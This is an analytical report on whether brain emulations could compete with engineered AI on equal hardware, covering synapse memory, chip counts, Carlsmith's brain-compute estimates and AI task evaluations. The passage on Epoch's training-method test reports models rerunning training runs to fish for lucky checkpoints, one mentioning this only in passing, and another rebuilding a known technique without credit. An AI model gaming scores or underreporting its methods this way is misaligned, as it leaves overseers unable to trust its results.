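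The number of synapses matters much more, because the memory needed is proportional to it. The memo uses 170 trillion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and the most precise count, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Their website still lists the number of human synapses as "TBD". With 1,000 trillion synapses and no pruning, one emulation would need about 260,000 H100s and cost over half a million dollars an hour. With 100 trillion, it would need about 26,000 H100s.

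More detailed neuron models could make arithmetic the main limit again. Simulating five compartments per neuron uses the full arithmetic capacity of at least 2,300 chips, or 460 per compartment. At that rate, the neurons alone would need 46,000 chips with 100 compartments each, slightly more than storage needs in the unpruned case, and 230,000 chips with 500. An emulation that had to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology figure of 10²² FLOP/s would need about 77 million chips even at 16-bit precision, nearly twice the number forecast for the whole world.

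An emulation could also need less hardware if it can leave out some biological detail. If integrate-and-fire neurons are good enough, simulating the neurons takes very little arithmetic, although the synapses still need storing. Not copying the biology at all would reduce the requirement much further, since Joe Carlsmith, in a report for Coefficient Giving, estimates the brain's useful computation at only about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

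Someone who doesn't mind waiting might also save money by keeping most of the synapses in cheaper, slower memory. But the emulation would occupy its remaining chips for longer, so an hour of thought wouldn't necessarily cost less.

Better chips will help emulations less than gains in arithmetic speed suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer in 2004, with El Capitan, a leading one twenty years later. Arithmetic speed rose about 42,400-fold between them but memory only 540-fold, so a program that mainly needs memory would have gained about 80 times less than one that mainly needs arithmetic. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory could still hold one unpruned emulation with lasting plasticity, so the storage problem is one of cost.

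### Chips designed to work like brains

Neuromorphic chips avoid some of these problems. Engineers design them for event-driven simulation, so their circuits stay mostly idle until a spike arrives. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel has since developed the Loihi series, and in 2024 announced Hala Point, a system at Sandia National Laboratories with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

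Matching a human brain would take 75 Hala Points by neuron count but over 1,300 by synapse count, because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron and a human brain has about 2,000. The limit is again the number of synapses that must be stored, even on a neuromorphic chip.

Neuromorphic chips also work best with simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to convert to event-driven form because their state changes continuously, and these neurons account for most of the arithmetic once the synapses are event-driven. An emulation that needs detailed neurons would therefore gain less from this hardware than its design suggests. Networks with very high spike rates also gain less, because more of the chip's work goes to tracking events.

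A future neuromorphic machine with dense, cheap memory could still make emulations far cheaper. The equal-hardware assumption would not hold as stated, however, because the emulation and the engineered AI would run on different chips. They would have to be compared by cost or energy, and the emulation's owners would have to pay to develop and manufacture a specialised chip that few other customers might want.

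### Simulations at human scale

The largest simulations so far give a rough check on these estimates. Lu and colleagues at Fudan University ran a model of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 GPUs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model had 47.8 trillion synapses, a little over a quarter of the memo's number. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain, depending on whether the neurons fired 7, 15 or 30 times a second.

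Dividing the number of synaptic events by the time taken gives each GPU's actual throughput. If the slowest run was the one with the most spikes, each GPU in Lu's cluster handled roughly 400 to 900 million events a second. In the memo's central case, each H100 would have to handle nearly five billion a second to keep up with a person, which is 5 to 13 times as many. An H100 is much more powerful than the GPUs in Lu's cluster, which had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, so the target isn't absurd. But the software would still have to reach it while passing spikes between 20,000 chips.

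All the GPUs together had about 224 terabytes of memory, or less than five bytes for each synapse. The team could fit a human-sized network into so little memory partly because each synapse stored much less than an emulation that learns would need, by the memo's estimate.

An earlier simulation covered only the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contains most of the brain's neurons. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer. Their model ran 578 times slower than real time and reproduced one reflex, in which the eyes follow a moving scene.

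None of this is evidence that a human emulation would work at the memo's level of detail. Lu and colleagues used brain scans instead of a wiring diagram to estimate how many neurons each 3-millimetre cube of brain contained and how strongly the cubes were connected, and filled in the rest statistically. Then they adjusted the model until its activity resembled that of people looking at pictures in a scanner. The match was fairly good, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model's predictions of how people would rate the pictures emotionally correlated at 0.66 with their actual ratings. The simulation is good evidence about the hardware, but it is weak evidence about minds, because a scanner averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time and a great many different networks could match the scans equally well.

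### Fruit flies

Researchers have the wiring diagram of the fruit fly brain and more than enough hardware to simulate it. An adult fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Under the reference model, simulating its brain takes about 4.5 trillion FLOP/s and 0.8 gigabytes of memory, so a single H100 could run about 15 fly brains in real time, even without event-driven simulation.

The Janelia research campus, with help from Google, released the wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fly's whole central nervous system. It covers both the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a simulated brain can in principle control a simulated body. Soon afterwards, in 2026, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and the shooter Doom, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency.

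Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and found that most of those whose code he could find did not complete the loop from sensation through the brain to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it could play only the one track it had learned, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or trained the connectome itself. Such a network may succeed because of the training, whatever wiring it starts with. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to sense and act in a full loop is still a research problem.

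He also explains why a wiring diagram isn't enough. It gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not the strength of each synapse, the delay before it acts, or the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers have to guess these, take them from other studies, or fit them to data.

The most encouraging result comes from a fly brain model built largely on guesses. Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron identical properties. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, found by trial and error, and made the result positive for excitatory connections and negative for inhibitory ones. Even so, the model correctly predicted how some of the circuits for feeding and grooming respond when researchers activate particular neurons. This suggests that the low end of the range of hardware estimates may be enough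 for some circuits.

Extending this to people is risky. Flies' brains are very similar to one another, and their wiring largely fixes what they do. As Mineault points out, much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. What a person has learned is probably stored partly in the exact strengths of synapses, which Shiu's model replaces with a simple count of synapses. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades, yet the best simulation of it can crawl but can't learn.

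For these small animals, cheaper chips would make little difference. The main obstacle is a lack of data, according to the *Press & Media* page of MxSchons GmbH, the company that coordinated the brain emulation report. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend recording the activity, wiring and chemistry of the same individual worm, fish or fly in as much detail as possible, then finding out which details a model needs to behave like the animal. If a model of a fly needed only simple neurons and the right synapse strengths, that would support an estimate of tens of thousands of H100s for a human. If it had to include the chemistry inside the fly's cells, a human emulation might need more chips than the world has.

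## How much computation does human thinking need without the biological detail?

Suppose somebody simulates a pocket calculator by computing the state of every transistor at every tick of its clock. If the calculator has 5,000 transistors and takes 200 ticks to add two numbers, the simulation needs a million operations to find a sum that the computer running it could have found with one. The million operations measure how much computation it takes to copy the calculator, which is almost unrelated to how much it takes to add.

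An emulation may waste computation in the same way. Ions cross a living neuron's membrane without anyone calculating where they go, but a chip emulating the neuron has to compute these flows, even if all that matters for thinking is whether the neuron fires. The emulation overhead is the amount of computation used to simulate the biology divided by the amount that the thinking needs. For the reference emulation, the first number is 14 exaFLOP/s. The second is harder to find, because nobody knows what the brain does that corresponds to the calculator's addition.

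In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do any mental task that a typical human brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts. The software wouldn't have to work the way a brain does or contain anyone's memories. The answer isn't a minimum, because studying the brain can show how much computation is enough but not whether a better design would use less.

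An estimate based on a computer chip's individual parts can greatly exceed the computation the chip performs. The V100, an older NVIDIA chip, has about 20 billion transistors, and its clock ticks about a billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip can perform only about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. When programmers simulated the 6502, a much simpler processor, transistor by transistor, each tick of its clock took about a million ticks of a modern computer's clock.

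Finding the right level of description is hard even with perfect access to the machine. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. They could observe and alter any part of it, but the methods revealed only interesting patterns, not how its processing is organised.

### Counting the brain's mechanisms

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computation human thinking takes, and gave the most weight to counting the operations needed to reproduce what neurons do. A neuron can influence thought only through the signals it sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can ignore everything else that happens inside the neuron.

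Most signals arrive at synapses as spikes. Neurons seem to fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, partly because spikes use so much energy. By one calculation, firing 1.8 times a second on average would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so they receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. Simulating each arrival might take a single operation, adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations, in case details such as the changing flow of current after a spike also matter.

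The program must also compute when each neuron fires. A unit like those in artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, needs about 100 FLOP/s. A simplified spiking neuron model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needs about 10,000 FLOP/s, and a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with one compartment needs about a million.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses each second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
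| Operations per arrival | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for synapses** | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| **FLOP/s for firing** | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Learning might add little to this. Gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks, takes roughly twice as much computation as running the same network without learning. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to recent spikes may take three to five operations per update. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per arriving spike for learning too, but calls this one of the largest uncertainties. He expects the brain's other signals to add less, since most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed. Glia, for instance, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. The method's overall range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

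The main weakness is that nobody has shown that such simple models can think. The result also depends heavily on counting spikes instead of time steps. If every synapse needed just one operation per millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, synapses alone would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The reference emulation updates its synapses this way, which is largely why it needs so much computation.

The range could also be too high. In local networks of thousands of neurons, recorded activity often follows only about ten independent variables. If only those variables matter, a program could track them directly without simulating most of the neurons.

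### Scaling up from machines that match part of the brain

Another approach is to find an artificial system that does the job of one part of the brain, then multiply its cost by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in the 1980s with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process what we see. He treated it as detecting edges and movement, which took about 100 calculations each time in his experience with robot vision. A million fibres leave the retina, and he allowed ten detections a second for each:

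1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether size is measured by neurons, synapses, weight or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

More recent neural networks predict the actual spikes that retinal cells send to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that two of them would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. These retina figures are at least 10,000 times Moravec's. Moravec left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. But part of the gap may be emulation overhead on a small scale, since he estimated the computation needed for the task, while the networks reproduce the behaviour of the cells.

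A second comparison uses the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, can sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, using a billion operations per photograph. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle guesses were that this work occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain and that fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much computation, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

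The guess about the brain's share may have no right answer. The visual cortex does much more than label pictures. In mice, for example, its activity reflects how the animal is moving. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He therefore treats these results only as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low.

### Limits from energy and communication

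Physics offers a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature *T* and Boltzmann's constant *k*. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is

*kT* ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing one by the other gives the most bits it could erase:

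20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it does arithmetic. If each operation erased only one bit, an ideal computer running on the same power as the brain could reach 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The figure falls to about 10²¹ with eight-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ with the multiplier circuits in today's chips.

This limit isn't strict, because computation doesn't have to erase information. A computer can in principle run its steps reversibly and perform very long calculations while erasing almost nothing. If the brain did this, matching it on an ordinary chip could take more operations than the limit allows. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought the brain needs far less than one operation per bit erased, but not all agreed. The limit is also too high to settle much. It would allow thinking to need the full 14 exaFLOP/s of the reference emulation,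 in which case there would be no overhead.

The last method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. AI Impacts estimated that 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ messages travel along the brain's connections each second. The few computers it examined handled about 1.7 billion such messages per second for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would be equivalent to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But there is little reason to expect the same ratio in a brain, where every neuron has thousands of connections and does relatively simple work. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly and did not check the numbers.

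### The estimate and its limits

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching it needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are personal judgements, and he warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

Since then, researchers have revised their compute estimates for emulation more than those for thinking. The figure of 14 exaFLOP/s for emulation comes from work published in 2025 and 2026, but the 2026 calculation that an emulation would need 20,000 H100s still used Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain's useful work, so it adds no independent support for his number.

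### What one simulated neuron needed

The low estimates assume that very little of the computing happens inside a neuron. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), the units in artificial networks reflect what neuroscientists knew about neurons in the 1950s. These units add up their inputs and apply a simple rule to the total. In real neurons, the branches that receive most signals, called dendrites, also do some processing.

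Simulating a neuron whose branches do their own processing needn't add much computation. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes about 1,000 operations, and a firing rule might take ten more, for a total of 1,010. If the neuron instead has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply their own ten-operation rule, the branches take 1,100 operations and the cell body takes 20 to combine their results, for a total of 1,120. The branched neuron can compute more complex functions with only 11% more computation. The increase is larger if the program has to update every branch at every time step, including when no spikes arrive.

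In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a type of neuron in the cortex. They stimulated the model's synapses in random patterns and trained the networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers to do this accurately. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

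Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage around them. When the researchers removed their contribution, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated that the larger network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to simulate one cell. For each simulated millisecond, its first layer performs about 5.7 million multiplications and the other six layers perform 3.4 million in total, with each multiplication followed by an addition. The network needs nearly 6,000 times as much computation as the reference emulation's five-compartment neuron. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons this way would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central estimate.

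However, multiplying by every neuron in the brain overstates the total. About 80% of neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells with relatively few synapses. Counting only the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons would bring the total down to around 3 × 10²⁰, even if all of them were as complicated as the one in the experiment.

The network's size is also only an upper bound on the cell's complexity, as Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge, because a smaller network might work too. They also required the network to match the voltage and the timing of individual spikes very closely, and thinking may not depend on either so precisely. The target was itself a simulation, so any error in the biological model carries over to the network.

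Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the neuron can do everything the network can. A supercomputer may struggle to predict a hurricane, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing the neuron's abilities directly by trying to teach a real neuron of this type to recognise handwritten digits. If it learned to do so, that would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very sceptical that it could.

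The energy limit gives another reason for doubt. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the networks would exceed the 10²¹ eight-bit operations per second that an ideal ordinary computer could perform on 20 watts. It seems much more likely that the networks are an inefficient way to reproduce what the brain does than that the brain computes in a very unusual way.

Carlsmith gave the result limited weight partly because it was new and unpublished. It has since been published in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), but his other reasons still apply. Even so, the experiment makes very low estimates less certain. It also shows that a program can skip much of the biological detail, since in the researchers' tests the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated.

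### Is the brain already close to the limit?

If evolution has made the brain about as efficient as anything can be, engineers might seem to have little room to beat it. Jacob Cannell argues that it has in the LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know*. Gietelink Oldenziel summarises the argument in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* as a claim that the brain has reached a physical frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth. At that frontier, no design can improve one of these without worsening another. Gietelink Oldenziel calls the claims radical, and they drew enough disagreement to prompt a prize contest.

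Laughlin and colleagues calculated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 100,000 to 100 million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. But Kempes and colleagues found in 2017 that the machinery that builds proteins comes within about a factor of ten of Landauer's limit, so biology can get close to the minimum in at least some processes.

Cannell's supporters can reply that the bare minimum is an unfair standard, because it covers only the slow, ideal erasure of a bit, while a brain must also move information quickly and reliably over long distances. But then the frontier depends on materials. Even if nothing built from cells could do better, a machine with metal wires, optical links or reversible circuits might.

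For emulations, most of this dispute is beside the point. The amount of useful work a mind gets from a joule of energy is the product of two things:

work per joule = (work per operation) × (operations per joule)

The second factor, operations per joule, depends on the hardware. A human brain may perform a remarkable number of operations per joule, but an emulation is only as efficient as its chips. At full speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts, 35 times the power a brain uses. An emulation on 20,000 of these chips could draw up to 14 million watts, 700,000 times as much as the brain. An engineered AI on the same chips uses the same energy per chip, so the brain's efficiency gives the emulation no advantage.

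Only the first factor, algorithmic efficiency, can carry over in the move. There are good reasons to expect the brain's algorithms to be suboptimal. The brain had to fit inside a skull, grow from a limited set of genes and run on slow, unreliable cells, and evolution could not start from scratch. For example, because single neurons are noisy, the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same quantity. Digital circuits have very little noise, but a faithful emulation would still simulate all the extra neurons, and probably their noise.

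On the other hand, the brain's methods may be hard to improve on. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* includes the argument that brains and artificial networks end up doing mostly the same computations, because the task determines the solution. Some evidence supports this. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects, and its internal activity predicted about half of the explainable variation in the responses of neurons late in a monkey's visual system. Language models that predict missing words also develop activity resembling the brain's.

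Similar activity doesn't prove equal efficiency, since two programs can compute the same thing with very different numbers of operations. But if the argument is right, engineers are already finding the brain's best methods without copying a brain, and an emulation would have little algorithmic advantage to offset the extra computation needed to simulate its biology.

### The emulation overhead

Dividing the emulation's 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s by Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives an overhead factor of about 14,000. Event-driven simulation, which updates synapses only when spikes arrive, reduces the emulation's arithmetic to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and the overhead to about 320. The table shows how both overheads depend on how much computation thinking needs.

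| Computation needed for thinking | Overhead, updating everything at every step | Overhead, event-driven |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1,400,000 | 32,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 14,000 | 320 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 140 | 3 |

The bottom row suggests that the overhead could almost disappear if thinking depends on more biological detail than Carlsmith expects. If thinking takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would depend on Hodgkin–Huxley neurons much like those in the emulation. But if it depended on much more detail than that, the reference emulation would be too simple to work, and a successful one would need more compute too. Discovering that neurons do complicated computations would therefore raise the compute needed for both thinking and emulation, without necessarily bringing the two figures closer together.

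The overhead in chips has to be estimated separately, because memory determines how many chips an emulation needs. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that a computer has all the memory and bandwidth it can use. A single H100 can nearly provide 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it can't store a number for every synapse in a human brain. At one byte each, 170 trillion synapses would fill about 2,100 H100s. An unpruned emulation that can learn needs about 44,000, even with many of its values stored in fewer bits. The overhead in chips is therefore only about 20-fold if thinking needs as many stored numbers as the brain has synapses, but it could be in the thousands if thinking needs far fewer. We can't determine which is true from either Carlsmith's methods or the single-neuron experiment.

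Excellent human algorithms wouldn't remove this penalty. Suppose that human algorithms get *A* times as much useful work as an engineered AI's from each operation that the thinking itself needs, and that the emulation overhead is *V*. If both minds run the same total number of operations, then

emulation's output / engineered AI's output = *A* / *V*

If human algorithms were 100 times better than the AI's and the overhead were a factor of 320, the emulation would do less than a third as much useful work as the AI. Only one operation in 320 would contribute to the thinking, and the rest would simulate the cells. An engineer who understood the algorithms could run them without simulating the cells and keep the hundredfold advantage.

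Until somebody understands the algorithms behind human thinking, emulation could be the only way to run them on a chip. Even without that understanding, distillation (training a model that needs less computation to imitate the emulation) might remove some of the overhead of simulating biological detail. Otherwise, an emulation would outperform engineered AI on the same hardware only on tasks where the advantage of human algorithms is larger than that overhead.

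## What does an engineered AI do with the same hardware?

A language model has no cells to simulate, so its running cost is much easier to estimate than an emulation's. To produce a token, the chip multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so a model that uses *N* weights for each token and produces *r* tokens a second needs about

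2 × *N* × *r* FLOP/s

Many large models contain hundreds of sub-networks, known as experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so *N* counts only the weights in use, or active parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is about 2% of an H100's peak, and a fiftieth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a human brain. The reference emulation needs 16,000 times as much, even with event-driven synapses.

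The 100 billion parameter figure is only an illustration. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their models' sizes, so the best public figures come from downloadable models. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. At 100 tokens a second, V3 needs 7.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1% of an H100's peak.

The rule leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a chip can generate text. Many users can share the model's weights, but the chip must also keep a separate record of each conversation, called the key-value cache, and read it for every new token. DeepSeek's model stores about 70 kilobytes for each token it has read or written, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, takes up 7 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 2.1 milliseconds to read that much, so it can produce at most about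 480 tokens a second in total across all conversations of this length, however many it handles. The rule also leaves out the arithmetic needed to compare each new token with all the earlier ones.

### Instances on one emulation's chips

The memo that puts an emulation at 20,000 H100s estimates that the same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. But that is roughly the number of chips needed to hold one copy of a large model's weights. Each copy can serve many users at once, so the number of minds at work is much larger than the memo's count of copies.

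DeepSeek reported that on one day in early 2025, its service used an average of about 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and produced 168 billion tokens of output. That is about 1,070 tokens per second per chip, counting the chips that were processing prompts. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each chip served about 50 users at once. At the same rate, 20,000 chips would serve about a million.

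These conversations were mostly short, averaging about 5,000 tokens, but an AI agent working on a large project may need far more text in its context. If half of each chip's memory is free for conversations of 100,000 tokens, each chip can hold between five and six of them. The leading models of late 2026 may also be much larger than DeepSeek's, so the last row of the table is for a hypothetical model that needs ten times as much of everything.

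| How the instances are counted | Instances on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| One per copy of the weights, as in the memo | 1,250–2,500 |
| DeepSeek's service, short conversations | about 1,000,000 |
| The same model, 100,000-token conversations | about 110,000 |
| A model ten times as demanding, 100,000-token conversations | about 11,000 |

Even the number in the last row is more than four times the memo's upper figure. An unpruned emulation needs 40,000 chips, which would double every number in the table.

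The memo's price comparison holds up better, because companies that sell access to a model already take sharing into account when they set their prices. A 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million. An emulation that spent three hours on the same document would cost $120,000, over a million times as much. A model that reasons at length before it answers might use a hundred times as many tokens, but the emulation would still cost over ten thousand times as much.

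### AI and skilled people on the same tasks

Cheap instances are useful only if they do good work. Nobody can yet compare an emulation with an AI on the same task, but a faithful emulation of an expert would answer roughly as the expert does, so we can test AI against living experts instead.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve to their results. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the curve is logistic, which in terms of the human time *t* amounts to

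chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

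OpenAI's internal use of agents gives a rough price for this work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher there used $2,400 of agent time a day in October 2026, at list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. That works out to about $50 per agent-hour, which is approximate because it divides a median by an average. If an agent spends three hours on a task that takes an expert 12, and succeeds half the time, each success costs about $300. An emulated expert working at human speed would cost $480,000 for the same task.

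Uncertainty in METR's measurements can't account for all of a gap that large. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatically checked scores, and the human testers know as little about the project as a new hire would. On the work that OpenAI's researchers actually delegate, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a horizon of only two or three hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has observed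 internally. The comparison isn't exact, since researchers choose which tasks to delegate, but the gap is a good reason not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of an expert's ordinary job.

Forecasting is a cleaner test of judgement, because everyone answers the same questions and the outcomes show who was right. Between May and August 2026, ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus competed against a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be luck (*p* = 0.935). A year earlier, they had led by 20 points. However, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found AI and human forecasters about equal.

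AI does worse when a task has many parts and no simple score. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. The best two models scored 65% on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In a test that included newer models, none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best result in July 2026 on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that includes architecture, animation and data analysis, was 16.1%.

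### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery that people had already made. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

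On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. With training time held roughly equal, the legitimate part of its gain was 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

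Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the human technique without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results.

This is one invention, so it can't show how often AI would fail at others, but an independent study had a similar result. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. They were judging rivals to their own work, but the reasons for failure were specific. The agents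 misjudged what was worth publishing, for example, and were poor at backing out of dead ends.

The human researchers were clearly better here, but emulating them would take far more computation. An emulation on 20,000 chips uses 3,000 chip-hours in nine minutes. If the invention took one expert 1,000 hours, an emulation of that expert would use 20 million chip-hours on thinking alone, enough for more than 6,000 attempts by Sol or Fable. Whether those attempts would be a better use of the chips depends on whether any would succeed and whether anyone could identify the successful ones.

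### What extra copies can't do

If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time:

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.999

Copies of one model aren't independent, however, because they have the same weights and so tend to share weaknesses. In an example from METR, an agent based on GPT-5, an older model, attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the attempts could raise its success rate from about half to about two thirds, but not to 99.9%. METR makes only six attempts at each task, so thousands of attempts might solve a few more.

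Extra attempts also need a reliable way to pick out the good ones. A computer can time a program or check a formal proof, so somebody can run a thousand copies and keep the best result. AI systems have done well on two tasks that have a precise score. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes an AI system that beat the best human versions of a piece of GPU code by more than 15%. The experts who had set the task thought its strategy resembled the best human ones, "but executed better". *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5, which failed to invent a training method, set a record for the fastest training of a small image-recognition network.

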